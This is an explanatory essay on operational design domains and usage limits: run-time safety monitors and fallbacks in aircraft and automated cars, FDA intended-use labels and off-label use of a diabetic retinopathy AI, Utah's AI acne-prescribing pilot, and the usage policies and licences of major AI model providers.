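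*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this design that the standards body ASTM has published for aircraft. Its advantage is that the proof of safety can rest on the monitor, the switch and the backup, without having to show that the neural network always behaves well. One system the paper cites uses a learned controller to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centreline, while a monitor checks for large deviations. In another, the monitor detects when the network's performance has degraded and switches to a different network or a conventional controller.

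The switch must come while the backup can still recover. Suppose a car has to stop before a certain point, such as the end of its mapped road. It is travelling at speed v, the backup can slow it at a rate b, and τ is the delay between the monitor's measurement and the start of braking. The distance d left at the time of the measurement must satisfy

$$d\ge v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², the car travels 10 m during the delay and another 50 m while braking, 60 m in all. If the monitor reacts only 50 m before the stopping point, the car will pass that point at about 32 km/h, even though it was still within its limits when the monitor reacted. The monitor also has to allow for the worst the untrusted controller might do during the delay. If that controller could accelerate the car at 2 m/s², the total rises to about 65 m.

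The ASTM standard leaves the choice of limits to the developer. A limit that triggers too late makes the backup useless, and one that triggers very early often gives the backup control unnecessarily. Near the limit, the system may also switch rapidly to the backup and back, which engineers call chattering. A common remedy is to return control from the backup only when the system is well inside the limit.

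Under a stricter rule, the neural network would not regain control for the rest of the trip after even one brief excursion from the domain. Torens and colleagues point out that if a mission depends on the network and its inputs often leave the domain, the system would seldom be available. The developer would then need a more reliable network, a backup that is nearly as good, or a narrower set of permitted operations.

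The backup also needs usable inputs. In fog, a conventional controller that steers by the same camera as the neural network gets the same poor images. Torens and colleagues found that most applications of run-time assurance concern the control function, with little discussion of how to check the inputs.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

The same formula applies when the backup is a human, but the delay is much longer. United Nations treaty records show that Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021. Under it, a system that must hand over control issues a transition demand and keeps driving while it waits. It must immediately suspend anything unrelated to driving on the car's built-in screens. Within 4 seconds it must escalate the demand and add a warning the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre". Unless there is a severe failure,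 it must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand began before doing so.

The highest speed the regulation allows is 130 km/h, or about 36 m/s. At that speed, the car covers about 361 m in 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², normally the regulation's maximum for this manoeuvre, takes another 9 seconds and 163 m. The total is 524 m, compared with 181 m for an automatic backup that starts braking after half a second.

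When a boundary is known in advance, such as the exit where the driver plans to leave the motorway, the system can easily give 524 m of notice, because a map can show the boundary from many times that distance. The regulation calls this a planned event and requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop before the boundary even if the driver does nothing.

The regulation requires a demand as soon as the system detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. It sets no minimum distance, and could hardly do so, because nobody can guarantee how far ahead a load will fall.

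A system may have little time to respond once it has left its domain, for example in sudden fog. Suppose a car at 130 km/h enters fog in which its sensors can detect obstacles only 50 m ahead. It covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. Even braking at 8 m/s², twice the normal limit for the manoeuvre, it would need about 80 m to stop. At 4 m/s², it can stop within 50 m only from 72 km/h or less, and slowing to that speed takes 4 seconds and 113 m. If it detected a stationary vehicle 50 m ahead while still slowing to 72 km/h, it would hit that vehicle unless it braked harder or steered around it.

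The car should slow down at once, without waiting for the driver, and the regulation allows this during the handover. But the system still has to drive for up to 10 seconds, and then perhaps stop, in the conditions that triggered the handover. So the maker needs test evidence for conditions somewhat worse than those in which the system may start, or the handover will take place outside the validated conditions.

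A handover also requires a driver who is awake. Under the United Nations rules, the system must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the system warns them for up to 15 seconds before issuing a transition demand. If a maker used the longest intervals allowed, a driver who fell asleep just after showing both signs could travel for 55 seconds, or nearly 2 km at 130 km/h, before the manoeuvre began. A camera that detects closed eyes could shorten the wait considerably.

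### A domain monitor in flight

The German Aerospace Center tested a domain monitor on a six-rotor drone that stood in for an air taxi. The drone carried a downward-facing camera and a neural network trained to detect people, because an air taxi must not begin landing if anyone is on the site. Torens and colleagues made twelve flights in October 2022, using mannequins in place of people.

Four sub-monitors checked the written limits. The drone had to fly between 20 and 50 m above the ground and no faster than 10 m/s, keep the camera within 10 degrees of its normal angle, and stay inside a geofence. A separate monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edge detail, the same four statistics that Dario and colleagues used for runway images. The software treated the network's detections as trustworthy only if both kinds of check passed.

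On six of the flights, the researchers deliberately broke the limits by flying too high, too low or too fast, or by tilting the camera 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded images by hand:

| Images | Detections that were correct | Mannequins found |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 74% | 51% |
| Within the written limits | 96% | 87% |

The written limits helped much more here than in the runway tests, where they were barely better than random rejection. But some of these flights were far outside the limits, such as one at 80 m when the maximum was 50 m. The limits would probably have helped less if more flights had been just past a limit, which may be more common in service.

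On the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so checking the limits on altitude, speed and angle could not reveal the blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy were also similar to those on normal flights. Only the edge measure clearly differed. Its highest value with the tape on was 0.01 and its lowest on normal flights was 0.1, so a threshold between the two would have separated all the taped images from the normal ones.

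That result is clear, but it comes from a single heavy blur that the researchers analysed after the flight. In the runway tests, a similar monitor often failed to detect a milder blur.

Even within the written limits, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. A domain monitor can't prevent those misses, because the conditions were acceptable. The network can process up to 15 images a second while the drone hovers, which gives it more chances to detect a person, but it may miss the same person repeatedly if the view hardly changes.

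The detector is outside its domain below 20 m, but the aircraft has to descend through those 20 m to land. The check must be complete before then, and it can't cover someone who walks onto the site afterwards. Torens, Gupta and colleagues explain in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* that a component may have a narrower domain than the aircraft so that developers can train and validate it with less effort. They also automatically convert written domains into monitoring code, which can include warning limits inside the final ones to give the pilot more time.

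### What the European guidance asks for

In its 2024 update to its guidance on machine learning in aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to design systems that can monitor whether inputs stay within both the range and the distribution for which the component's performance is guaranteed. The systems should also monitor their outputs and warn users of unsafe conditions early enough for them to act.

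If too much risk remains, the guidance calls for a further layer of protection, in which the system disables the machine-learning component and passes its job to a recovery system. The protective measures should be independent of one another.

The German tests provide little evidence about recovery, though they provide a good deal about monitoring inputs. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so an alarm could not change the drone's flight. It also ran on the same onboard computer as the neural network, and the researchers did not study independent hardware. In their design, the fallback is a pilot, who sees a warning light, a count of recently rejected images and the camera picture. The researchers did not test whether the pilot would have enough time to choose another landing site.

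### When the fallback does harm

If the detector wrongly reports a person on the landing site, an air taxi can wait, go elsewhere or ask a pilot for help. False alarms can use up these options, and Torens and colleagues warn that a false alarm can become dangerous once none are left. An attacker might cause false alarms on purpose, perhaps at several sites at once.

On a motorway, a needless handover gives control to someone who may have been reading a moment earlier. Regulation 157 makes a false alarm more disruptive if the driver doesn't respond, because after a minimum risk manoeuvre the function stays off until the car is next started. The rule is sensible if the driver was asleep, but irritating if they had good reason to think nothing was wrong.

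Drivers who get too many interruptions may stop using the function or look for a way to bypass its checks. Stopping does little harm if they drive attentively instead, but someone who switches off automatic emergency braking because of false alarms loses its protection on every road. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to set a monitor's limits loosely, even though this leaves less time to respond when an alarm is real.

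Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stops in its lane is a nuisance in a slow queue but a serious hazard at motorway speed. The original version of Regulation 157 allowed automated lane keeping only up to 60 km/h and within a single lane, which made it mainly a traffic-jam assistant, according to *ALKS*, a summary by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. The later version allows higher speeds only if the car can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so that it can try to reach the hard shoulder.

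The car may still stop in a traffic lane. It is allowed to change lanes only when doing so reduces the risk, and if there is no gap, it will stop in its current lane with its hazard lights on. A driver following at 65 mph who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 150 m to stop.

### Two Teslas stopped on freeways

In October 2025, two Tesla drivers died when other vehicles hit their stationary cars from behind. The first crash was on Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9:25 p.m. on October 6. WKMG ClickOrlando's *Fatal crash shuts down I-4 in Seminole County* (2025) reported that a 2020 Model 3 had stopped in the centre lane and that a semitrailer driver tried to avoid it but hit it. FOX 35's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025) reported that it was unclear why the car had stopped.

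The second crash was on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. on October 31. A pickup truck rear-ended another 2020 Model 3. Lambert (2026) noted in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* that early news reports did not mention driver assistance.

In August 2026, the news site Electrek matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* reports that the Florida crash and Tesla's filing agree on place, month, model and outcome, and that their times are minutes apart. Both filings list the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. Tesla redacted the crash description, the software version and the ODD field, as NHTSA's reporting order allows.

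These records leave most of the important questions open:

- Whether the system was Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.
- Why each car stopped, and how long it had been stationary.
- Whether the system was within its ODD.
- Whether the driver was conscious, and whether the car had given any warnings.

NHTSA's order requires a report if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. An engaged status therefore doesn't prove that the system caused the stop, or even that it was still on at impact.

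One possible explanation for the stop is phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. This is a known complaint about Teslas and the subject of a class action, according to Gizmodo's *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died*. Another is that the driver fell asleep or became ill and the system stopped the car. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* raises this possibility for both crashes.

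According to IBTimes UK's *Drunk Woman Driving Home Via Tesla Autopilot Apprehended, Charged With DUI*, a Tesla stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 75 in Florida in April 2026 after its driver failed to respond to a series of alerts. Troopers found her unresponsive at the wheel and said she was at more than twice the legal alcohol limit. This incident makes a fallback stop a plausible explanation for the two fatal crashes, though it doesn't show what happened in them.

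The two explanations call for different remedies. If the cause was phantom braking, Tesla would need to reduce errors in obstacle detection. If the cars stopped because their drivers were unresponsive, the software may have worked as designed, and the remedy would be a fallback that can reach the hard shoulder. Tesla's filings indicate that it holds data from both cars' event recorders and telematics, which might show which explanation is correct.

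## Intended-use labels and off-label use in medicine

A car can check its own speed and location before it lets a driver switch a function on, but software that reads a photograph of a patient's eye cannot directly check whether the patient is pregnant or has had eye surgery. Medicine therefore relies mainly on a written label and on staff who follow it.

### What the FDA clears

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a medical device for a stated intended use. For diagnostic AI, the statement usually specifies the disease, the patients, the type of user and the equipment that supplies the images. The maker proposes the wording and has to provide evidence for it. If the device is the first of its kind and the risk is moderate, the FDA can use a route called De Novo to create a new category with its own conditions. Makers of later products and new versions usually need to show only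 that these are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

The FDA authorized IDx-DR through the De Novo route in April 2018. IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, without a doctor interpreting the images. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore.

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's 2018 decision summary, which shows that the device's intended use closely follows the main trial. The maker enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary-care sites. All were at least 22, had no visual symptoms and had never been diagnosed with retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had no eye-imaging experience and received four hours of training. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the device detected 173 of 198 cases of more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621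 patients (89.5%).

The FDA also requires the maker to train users, describe the trial population on the label and warn against screening for other diseases.

### Why the label binds the maker more than the doctor

A maker may market a device only for its cleared use, but a doctor may also use it outside its label, which is called off-label use. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars the FDA from interfering when a practitioner prescribes or administers a legally marketed device to a patient for any condition, within a legitimate practitioner–patient relationship. A paediatrician may therefore use LumineticsCore on a 15-year-old with diabetes, but Digital Diagnostics may not advertise it for 15-year-olds.

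Doctors may use a device off-label because the FDA regulates products, while the states and the profession regulate medical practice. This lets doctors treat patients whom trials tend to leave out, such as children, but it also means that the label does little to limit how a clinic uses a device it owns. Under the FDA's rule on intended use, a maker's knowledge that doctors use its cleared device off-label is not enough by itself to show that the maker intends that use.

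A doctor who departs from the label takes on more responsibility. The FDA advises doctors who do so to be well informed about the product, have a firm scientific rationale and sound medical evidence, and keep records of the results. Off-label use is not automatically negligent, and a patient who sues generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the professional standard. But the doctor can't rely on the device's trial to defend the decision if it excluded patients like the one treated.

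This matters more for an autonomous device, because the doctor may be unable to check the result. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, which is unusual. A maker can estimate the cost of that promise for labelled use from the trial's error rate. It can't do this for a different camera or a younger patient, so a clinic would be unwise to assume that the promise covers off-label use.

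### What the retinopathy device can check

The US label in Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* limits the device to people aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. It also excludes patients who:

- have blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses can't correct;
- are pregnant;
- have a diagnosis of macular edema (swelling in the centre of the retina), radiation retinopathy or a blocked retinal vein;
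- have had laser treatment of the retina, injections into the eye or retinal surgery;
- are hypersensitive to light, take medication that makes them so, or have recently had photodynamic therapy, which combines a drug with laser light.

Staff must use one camera, the Topcon NW400, and must not use the device to look for glaucoma or any other disease.

The software can enforce very little of this. It analyses the photographs and needs no other information, according to the FDA's 2022 clearance summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. The checks divide roughly as follows:

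| Condition | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| Image quality | Software, which gives no result if quality is too low |
| Number of images of each eye | Software |
| Camera model | Staff; the FDA summaries describe no automatic check |
| Age, pregnancy, symptoms | Staff |
| Diabetes diagnosis, earlier retinopathy, eye treatment | Staff |

The maker could probably automate the camera check. The 2021 clearance summary, also among Innolitics' *IDx-DR* records, shows that the software accepts DICOM files, a medical image format with fields for the equipment's manufacturer and model. The software could also require someone to enter the patient's age and answer questions about pregnancy and eye history before it runs. This would catch users who forget to check, but not wrong answers or deliberate off-label use.

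The quality check works like the run-time monitors in vehicles, and it also needs a fallback. In the trial, 38 patients got an "insufficient quality" result, and 10 of them (26%) had more than mild retinopathy, about the same rate as among patients whose images the device could read. A rejected image therefore does not make disease less likely, and the label instructs staff to retest the patient immediately or refer them to an eye specialist.

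### A German hospital without exclusions

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the device at a specialist diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, in 2020 and 2021. The study accepted anyone with diabetes who agreed to take part. The 875 patients were aged 8 to 92, and some already had severe retinopathy or had had laser treatment. Staff used a Zeiss camera for 47 of them. Much of this would be off-label in the United States, but the hospital was using the device under European rules. Its version also sorted patients into four grades instead of two.

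Staff could not get a full set of images from 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%. It graded the remaining 555. The researchers compared those grades with an ophthalmologist's examination through dilated pupils:

| Result among graded patients | Share |
|---|---|
| Same grade as the ophthalmologist | 54.2% |
| Device's grade more severe | 41.0% |
| Device's grade less severe | 4.8% |

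Most of the errors would send a patient to a specialist unnecessarily, which is safer than missing the disease. The device identified 94.4% of the severe cases it graded. But it also gave a positive grade to 30.5% of all the patients whom the ophthalmologist found free of retinopathy.

These figures don't measure the effect of off-label use, although they look much worse than the US trial's. Calling a healthy eye mildly diseased is an error on a four-grade scale, but the US version would give the correct result because it reports only disease that is more than mild. The US trial's reference standard was three expert readers at a reading centre, while the German study's was one ophthalmologist per patient. Hunfeld and colleagues also didn't report accuracy separately for patients inside and outside the US label.

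The high rejection rate was probably due more to procedure than to the patients. Hunfeld and colleagues did not allow staff to dilate pupils or retake rejected photographs, in order to imitate a busy clinic. In the US trial, the software could read only 63% of patients' first images, taken without dilation. After retakes, and dilation where necessary, it could read 96%. The German figure was 71% of the patients who had images, so the device did at least as well there on a first attempt. A clinic that skips retakes and dilation loses much of the device's benefit even if every patient fits the label.

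Several conditions on the US exclusion list made it hard to get images. Staff failed to get a full set from about a third of patients with earlier laser treatment, and from half of the 16 with macular edema in the left eye. Staff can at least see these failures and refer the patient.

The Zeiss camera was a less obvious problem. Staff failed to get a full set of images from 40% of the patients they photographed with it. The published percentages imply that the software rejected the images of at most about another 35%, so it must have graded some patients from Zeiss images. At least that version of the software evidently did not block images from the Zeiss.

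Operator skill mattered too. The share of one medical student's images that were unreadable fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a 196-day break. The US trial tested newly trained staff, but staff at a clinic that uses the device only occasionally may be out of practice.

### Other cameras and younger patients

Digital Diagnostics has tried to widen the conditions for which it has evidence. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a study the company funded at eight US primary-care sites in 2023 for a version of its system with a handheld camera. The new camera takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. The company consulted the FDA on the study's design and registered the protocol publicly. The law would not require a doctor to take any of these steps before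 using a different camera on one patient.

Other makers' devices have their own lists of cameras. The FDA cleared AEYE-DS for two camera models, and an FDA clearance for EyeArt names three. How much the camera matters depends on the product. *Assessment of Correlation Between Diabetic Retinopathy and Metabolic Biomarkers Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that another system, EyeCheckup, detected 95.7% of cases of more than mild retinopathy with a Canon camera, 95.2% with the Topcon NW400 and 90.5% with the Optomed Aurora. The last figure comes from only 126 cases, and its confidence interval runs from 84% to 95%, so much of the difference could be due to chance.

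Age is harder to deal with, because there is a good reason to go off-label. Many young people with diabetes miss their eye exams. The *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* says that autonomous AI exams raised screening rates in paediatric care from 49% to 95%. In the randomised trial ACCESS, every young person offered an AI exam completed screening, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. Neither result shows how accurate the exam was.

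Even if the device were equally accurate in young people, a positive result would be less likely to be correct than in the US trial. About 5% of young people with type 1 diabetes have retinopathy, according to the workshop report. Suppose all of them had the more-than-mild form, which is a generous assumption, and the device kept its 87.4% sensitivity and 89.5% specificity. Out of 1,000 patients, it would correctly flag about 44 and wrongly flag about 100, so only about 30% of its positive results would be correct. In the trial, where researchers deliberately recruited higher-risk patients, the figure was 73%. A doctor may still consider these referrals worthwhile if the alternative is no exam, but would have to judge this without guidance from the label.

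### Chatbots and the FDA's line

Many people put medical questions to general chatbots that no regulator has cleared for medical use. Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Makers of general chatbots can disclaim such purposes, and many do so in their use policies. A disclaimer alone doesn't determine a chatbot's legal status, because the FDA can also consider its advertising, design and distribution.

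A general chatbot has no cleared use, so a doctor who asks it for a diagnosis is not using a device off-label in the usual sense. The chatbot has no label listing the patients for whom it works, and the FDA has not reviewed a trial of it. The doctor is still responsible for what they do with the answer.

Congress exempted some software for medical professionals from device regulation in 2016. To qualify, it must meet four conditions:

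- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

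IDx-DR fails the first condition because it analyses images. A program that gives patients a diagnosis fails the third, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. A program that recommends a drug to a doctor without an adequate explanation fails the fourth.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026. Under the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It still expects doctors to be able to review the reasoning behind the recommendation, which may be impossible in an emergency. Reviewing a large language model's reasoning is particularly difficult, because the model may give a plausible explanation that doesn't describe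 how it reached its answer.

Because regulation depends on the maker's intention, a company that sells an app to detect one skin disease may have to show the FDA that it works, while a chatbot that answers questions about every skin disease may escape review if its maker claims no medical purpose. Regulating by actual use would have problems too. It could extend to search engines and textbooks, which people also use to look up symptoms, and no trial could cover every question someone might ask a chatbot.

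### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot of a much narrower kind of medical AI with the company Nolla Health. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes the pilot as the first of its kind. According to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, an app photographs the patient's face, asks about their medical history and scores the severity of their acne. It can then prescribe a treatment.

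The app is for adults with mild to moderate acne, and it refers severe cases to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the app can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. This activation limit on the system's output means the app cannot prescribe a pill, whereas a chatbot might be talked into recommending an unsuitable one. The app may still mistake another skin condition for acne, or a patient may leave out something important from their history.

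Physician review loosens in three stages. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and physicians review them afterwards, daily, up to the 500th patient. After that, they check a sample each week. (Sunil counts prescriptions instead of patients.)

The early stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 cases without one, the limit would be about 0.6%. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real-world cases, so some disagreements are likely in the first 100, though they may not be serious.

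The weekly samples will be better at showing a gradual decline than at catching individual mistakes. If 1 prescription in 100 were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, the physician would have only about an 18% chance of finding an error in any one week. By the time an error was found, the patient might already be using the treatment.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), limits the company to the services in its approved proposal. Any change to the proposal needs written agreement from all parties. The contract also prohibits Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. This matters once the AI prescribes by itself, because no doctor then decides on each prescription and takes responsibility for it, as a doctor does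 in off-label use.

The agreement relaxes only state rules, and Nolla must still follow federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needed FDA review. The app would be hard to fit under the exemption for decision-support software because it analyses photographs of patients' skin and, after the first stage, prescribes without a professional's decision. The FDA sometimes chooses not to enforce its requirements for lower-risk software, but if it enforced them here, Utah's agreement would not protect Nolla.

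## Use policies and licences for general-purpose models

Makers of general-purpose models limit their use mainly by contract. Use policies mostly list forbidden uses and allow everything else, whether or not anyone has tested the model for it. A car's operational design domain (ODD), by contrast, lists the permitted conditions.

This is partly unavoidable, since nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a chatbot. But it means use policies deal with harmful uses and do little about uses for which a model is merely unreliable. A company that uses a model to translate machine manuals into a language the model handles badly probably breaks no rule in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, although Anthropic warns there that its products may not suit every use.

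Meta comes closer to stating validated conditions in the model card for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models, though the card does not stop developers from going beyond those conditions. (A model card describes a model's abilities and limits.) According to the card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Meta tested image understanding with up to five input images, and developers who use more should do their own testing. Another quoted passage puts languages and capabilities out of scope unless the card lists them as supported. Yet Meta also lets developers adapt the model to languages beyond the 12 supported ones if they follow the licence and take responsibility for safety.

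### Four companies' rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. Anthropic's policy is dated November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since December 17, 2024. Meta publishes a separate policy with each generation of Llama, and the one for Llama 4 dates from April 2025.

All four companies forbid child sexual abuse material, terrorism, fraud, malware and the promotion of self-harm, but they differ on much else. OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying, while Anthropic and Google ban deception in politics. A candidate's staff could therefore use Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft an honest leaflet, but not to fake an endorsement. Anthropic forbids erotic chats and Google forbids content made for sexual gratification, but OpenAI's rules on sexual content for adults forbid only sexual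 violence and non-consensual material. OpenAI also bans real-money gambling, which Anthropic's policy does not mention.

These differences probably have more to do with each company's view of harm than with what its model does well. The table compares the rules that matter most for keeping a model away from high-stakes uses:

| Policy | Weapons | Important decisions about people | What people must know |
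|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No design, development or targeting | Review by a qualified person | That AI helped produce the advice or decision |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No development, procurement or use | Human review of automated actions | No general rule |
| Google, December 2024 | No separate rule | Human supervision if the decision harms someone's rights | No general rule |
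| Meta, Llama policies | No illegal weapons or military use | No separate rule on human review | Known dangers of the system |

Anthropic's conditions are the most detailed. They apply in eleven areas, including medicine, credit, hiring and university admissions. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it or passes it on as advice. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI produced the recommendation, but need not name the model. Some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, need no human review. The conditions do not cover general information or internal drafts.

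In the earlier example, a company screens CVs with a general assistant. Anthropic would allow this if a qualified person reviewed the rankings and the company told applicants about the AI. OpenAI requires human review but no notice to applicants, and Google requires human supervision of decisions that do material harm to someone's rights. None of these companies asks for evidence that the assistant ranks applicants accurately or fairly. The reviewer has to make up for the missing evidence, much as the driver of a Level 2 car makes up for the system's limitations. A recruiter who has seen 300 sensible rankings may check the next one less carefully, and no camera monitors the recruiter's attention as one can monitor a driver's.

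Anthropic takes a more technical approach to models that control physical equipment. If a model steers a robot near people, a qualified person must be able to stop the robot at any time, and the robot must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. The equipment, or a controller independent of the model's output, must enforce any limits on speed, force or operating area. These safeguards are close to run-time assurance, but the customer has to build them.

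OpenAI has narrowed its rule on professional advice. Its earlier terms, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, barred users from getting tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The November 2026 version applies to people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others, so someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash no longer seems to break the rule.

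Google's terms for developers are stricter about medical use than its general policy. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) forbade developers to use Google's models for clinical practice, for medical advice, or for anything that needs a medical device regulator's approval. The version of March 23, 2026 also bars clinical use, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*. A clinic's software supplier could therefore build a product on OpenAI's model, with a doctor involved, but Google's developer terms would rule out the same product.

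Customers also have to keep up with policy changes. In August 2025 Anthropic limited its high-risk conditions to outputs that reach consumers and exempted dealings between businesses, but the current conditions apply to anyone who uses the model for a high-risk recommendation. A firm that built an internal tool for staff promotions under the old rules may now need a qualified reviewer and a notice to staff. A new use policy changes how a product works only after someone at the customer reads it and updates the product, whereas Ford can send a new list of approved roads directly to its cars, which then apply it.

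### How a contract reaches the end user

Accepting these terms takes very little. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to June 17, 2025, bind a business when it first consents electronically or first accesses the service, whichever comes earlier. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), individuals agree by using the service. American courts enforce online terms more readily against people who clicked to accept them than against people who were only given a link to them.

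Many people use a model through another company's product and never deal directly with the model's provider. Providers try to reach them through flow-down clauses, which require a customer to hold its own users to the provider's rules. OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 had customers promise not to break its policies or let their end users break them. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that a newer version took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic extends its policy to the customer's users and makes the customer responsible for everything done under the customer's account. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also covers models that customers derive from Google's health models.

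Customers have to pass on warnings as well as prohibitions. Anthropic requires businesses to tell their users not to rely on the model's factual statements without checking them. It also requires them to disclose that a public chatbot is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 treats failure to tell end users about a system's known dangers as a violation.

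Suppose a staffing firm builds a CV-screening tool on Claude and sells it to an employer, who lets it reject applicants with no human review. The employer has broken Anthropic's policy, but only the staffing firm has an account with Anthropic. Anthropic can suspend the firm's access. If a rejected applicant sues Anthropic, the firm must defend the case and pay any judgment, because it has agreed to indemnify Anthropic against claims over uses that violate the policy. The indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own lawbreaking or breach of contract.

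This indemnity could be worth far more to Anthropic than a claim for the breach. The contract limits ordinary damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses. If the staffing firm had paid $20,000, Anthropic could recover at most $20,000 for the breach. The limit does not apply to indemnities, so the firm might owe much more if the applicant won, although Anthropic could collect only what the firm was able to pay.

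OpenAI's 2025 terms put more risk on the customer than Anthropic's. OpenAI's terms required the customer to cover third-party claims related to its application, even if the application broke no rules. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer who stays within the policy has to cover only claims related to inputs and other data.

Providers also indemnify customers, but mainly against intellectual property claims. Anthropic protects paying customers against such claims if they follow its terms. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, a customer can lose protection for the model's output by disabling or ignoring relevant safety features, which gives businesses a reason to leave those features on. Neither indemnity covers harm to a patient from a wrong answer by the model. A general-purpose provider has no measured error rate for most of its customers' uses, unlike the maker of IDx-DR, which accepts liability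 for its device.

The providers have modest rights to inspect customers. Anthropic can make reasonable requests for information, including to verify who a customer is and how it uses the service, and the customer must cooperate. This does not give Anthropic a right to enter an office or examine a hiring system's records. OpenAI's 2025 customer obligations included no right to audit customers either, although customers could ask once a year for audit reports on OpenAI's own security.

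Suspension is more useful because a provider can do it without going to court. Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that a customer or one of its users is violating the policy, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Terminating the contract for a material breach takes longer because the customer has 30 days to fix the breach. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, OpenAI could first ask the customer to suspend the end user's account, then suspend it itself if the customer was slow.

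### Licences for downloadable weights

A provider can suspend an account only if the model runs on computers the provider controls or can cut off. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone who downloads them can run the model privately. The developer cannot monitor or stop this use, so it has to rely on the licence.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to comply with the law and follow the acceptable use policy. People who distribute copies must include a notice identifying the licence, which gives later recipients a chance to learn the terms. Meta asks the public to report violations by email. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta also invites researchers, government agencies and others whose use the policy currently prohibits to submit a request.

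According to a copy of the usage policy kept by AboutCode, Meta does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals living in the European Union or companies based there. People in the EU may still use products that contain the models. The restriction is only legal, and the weights will run equally well inside the EU.

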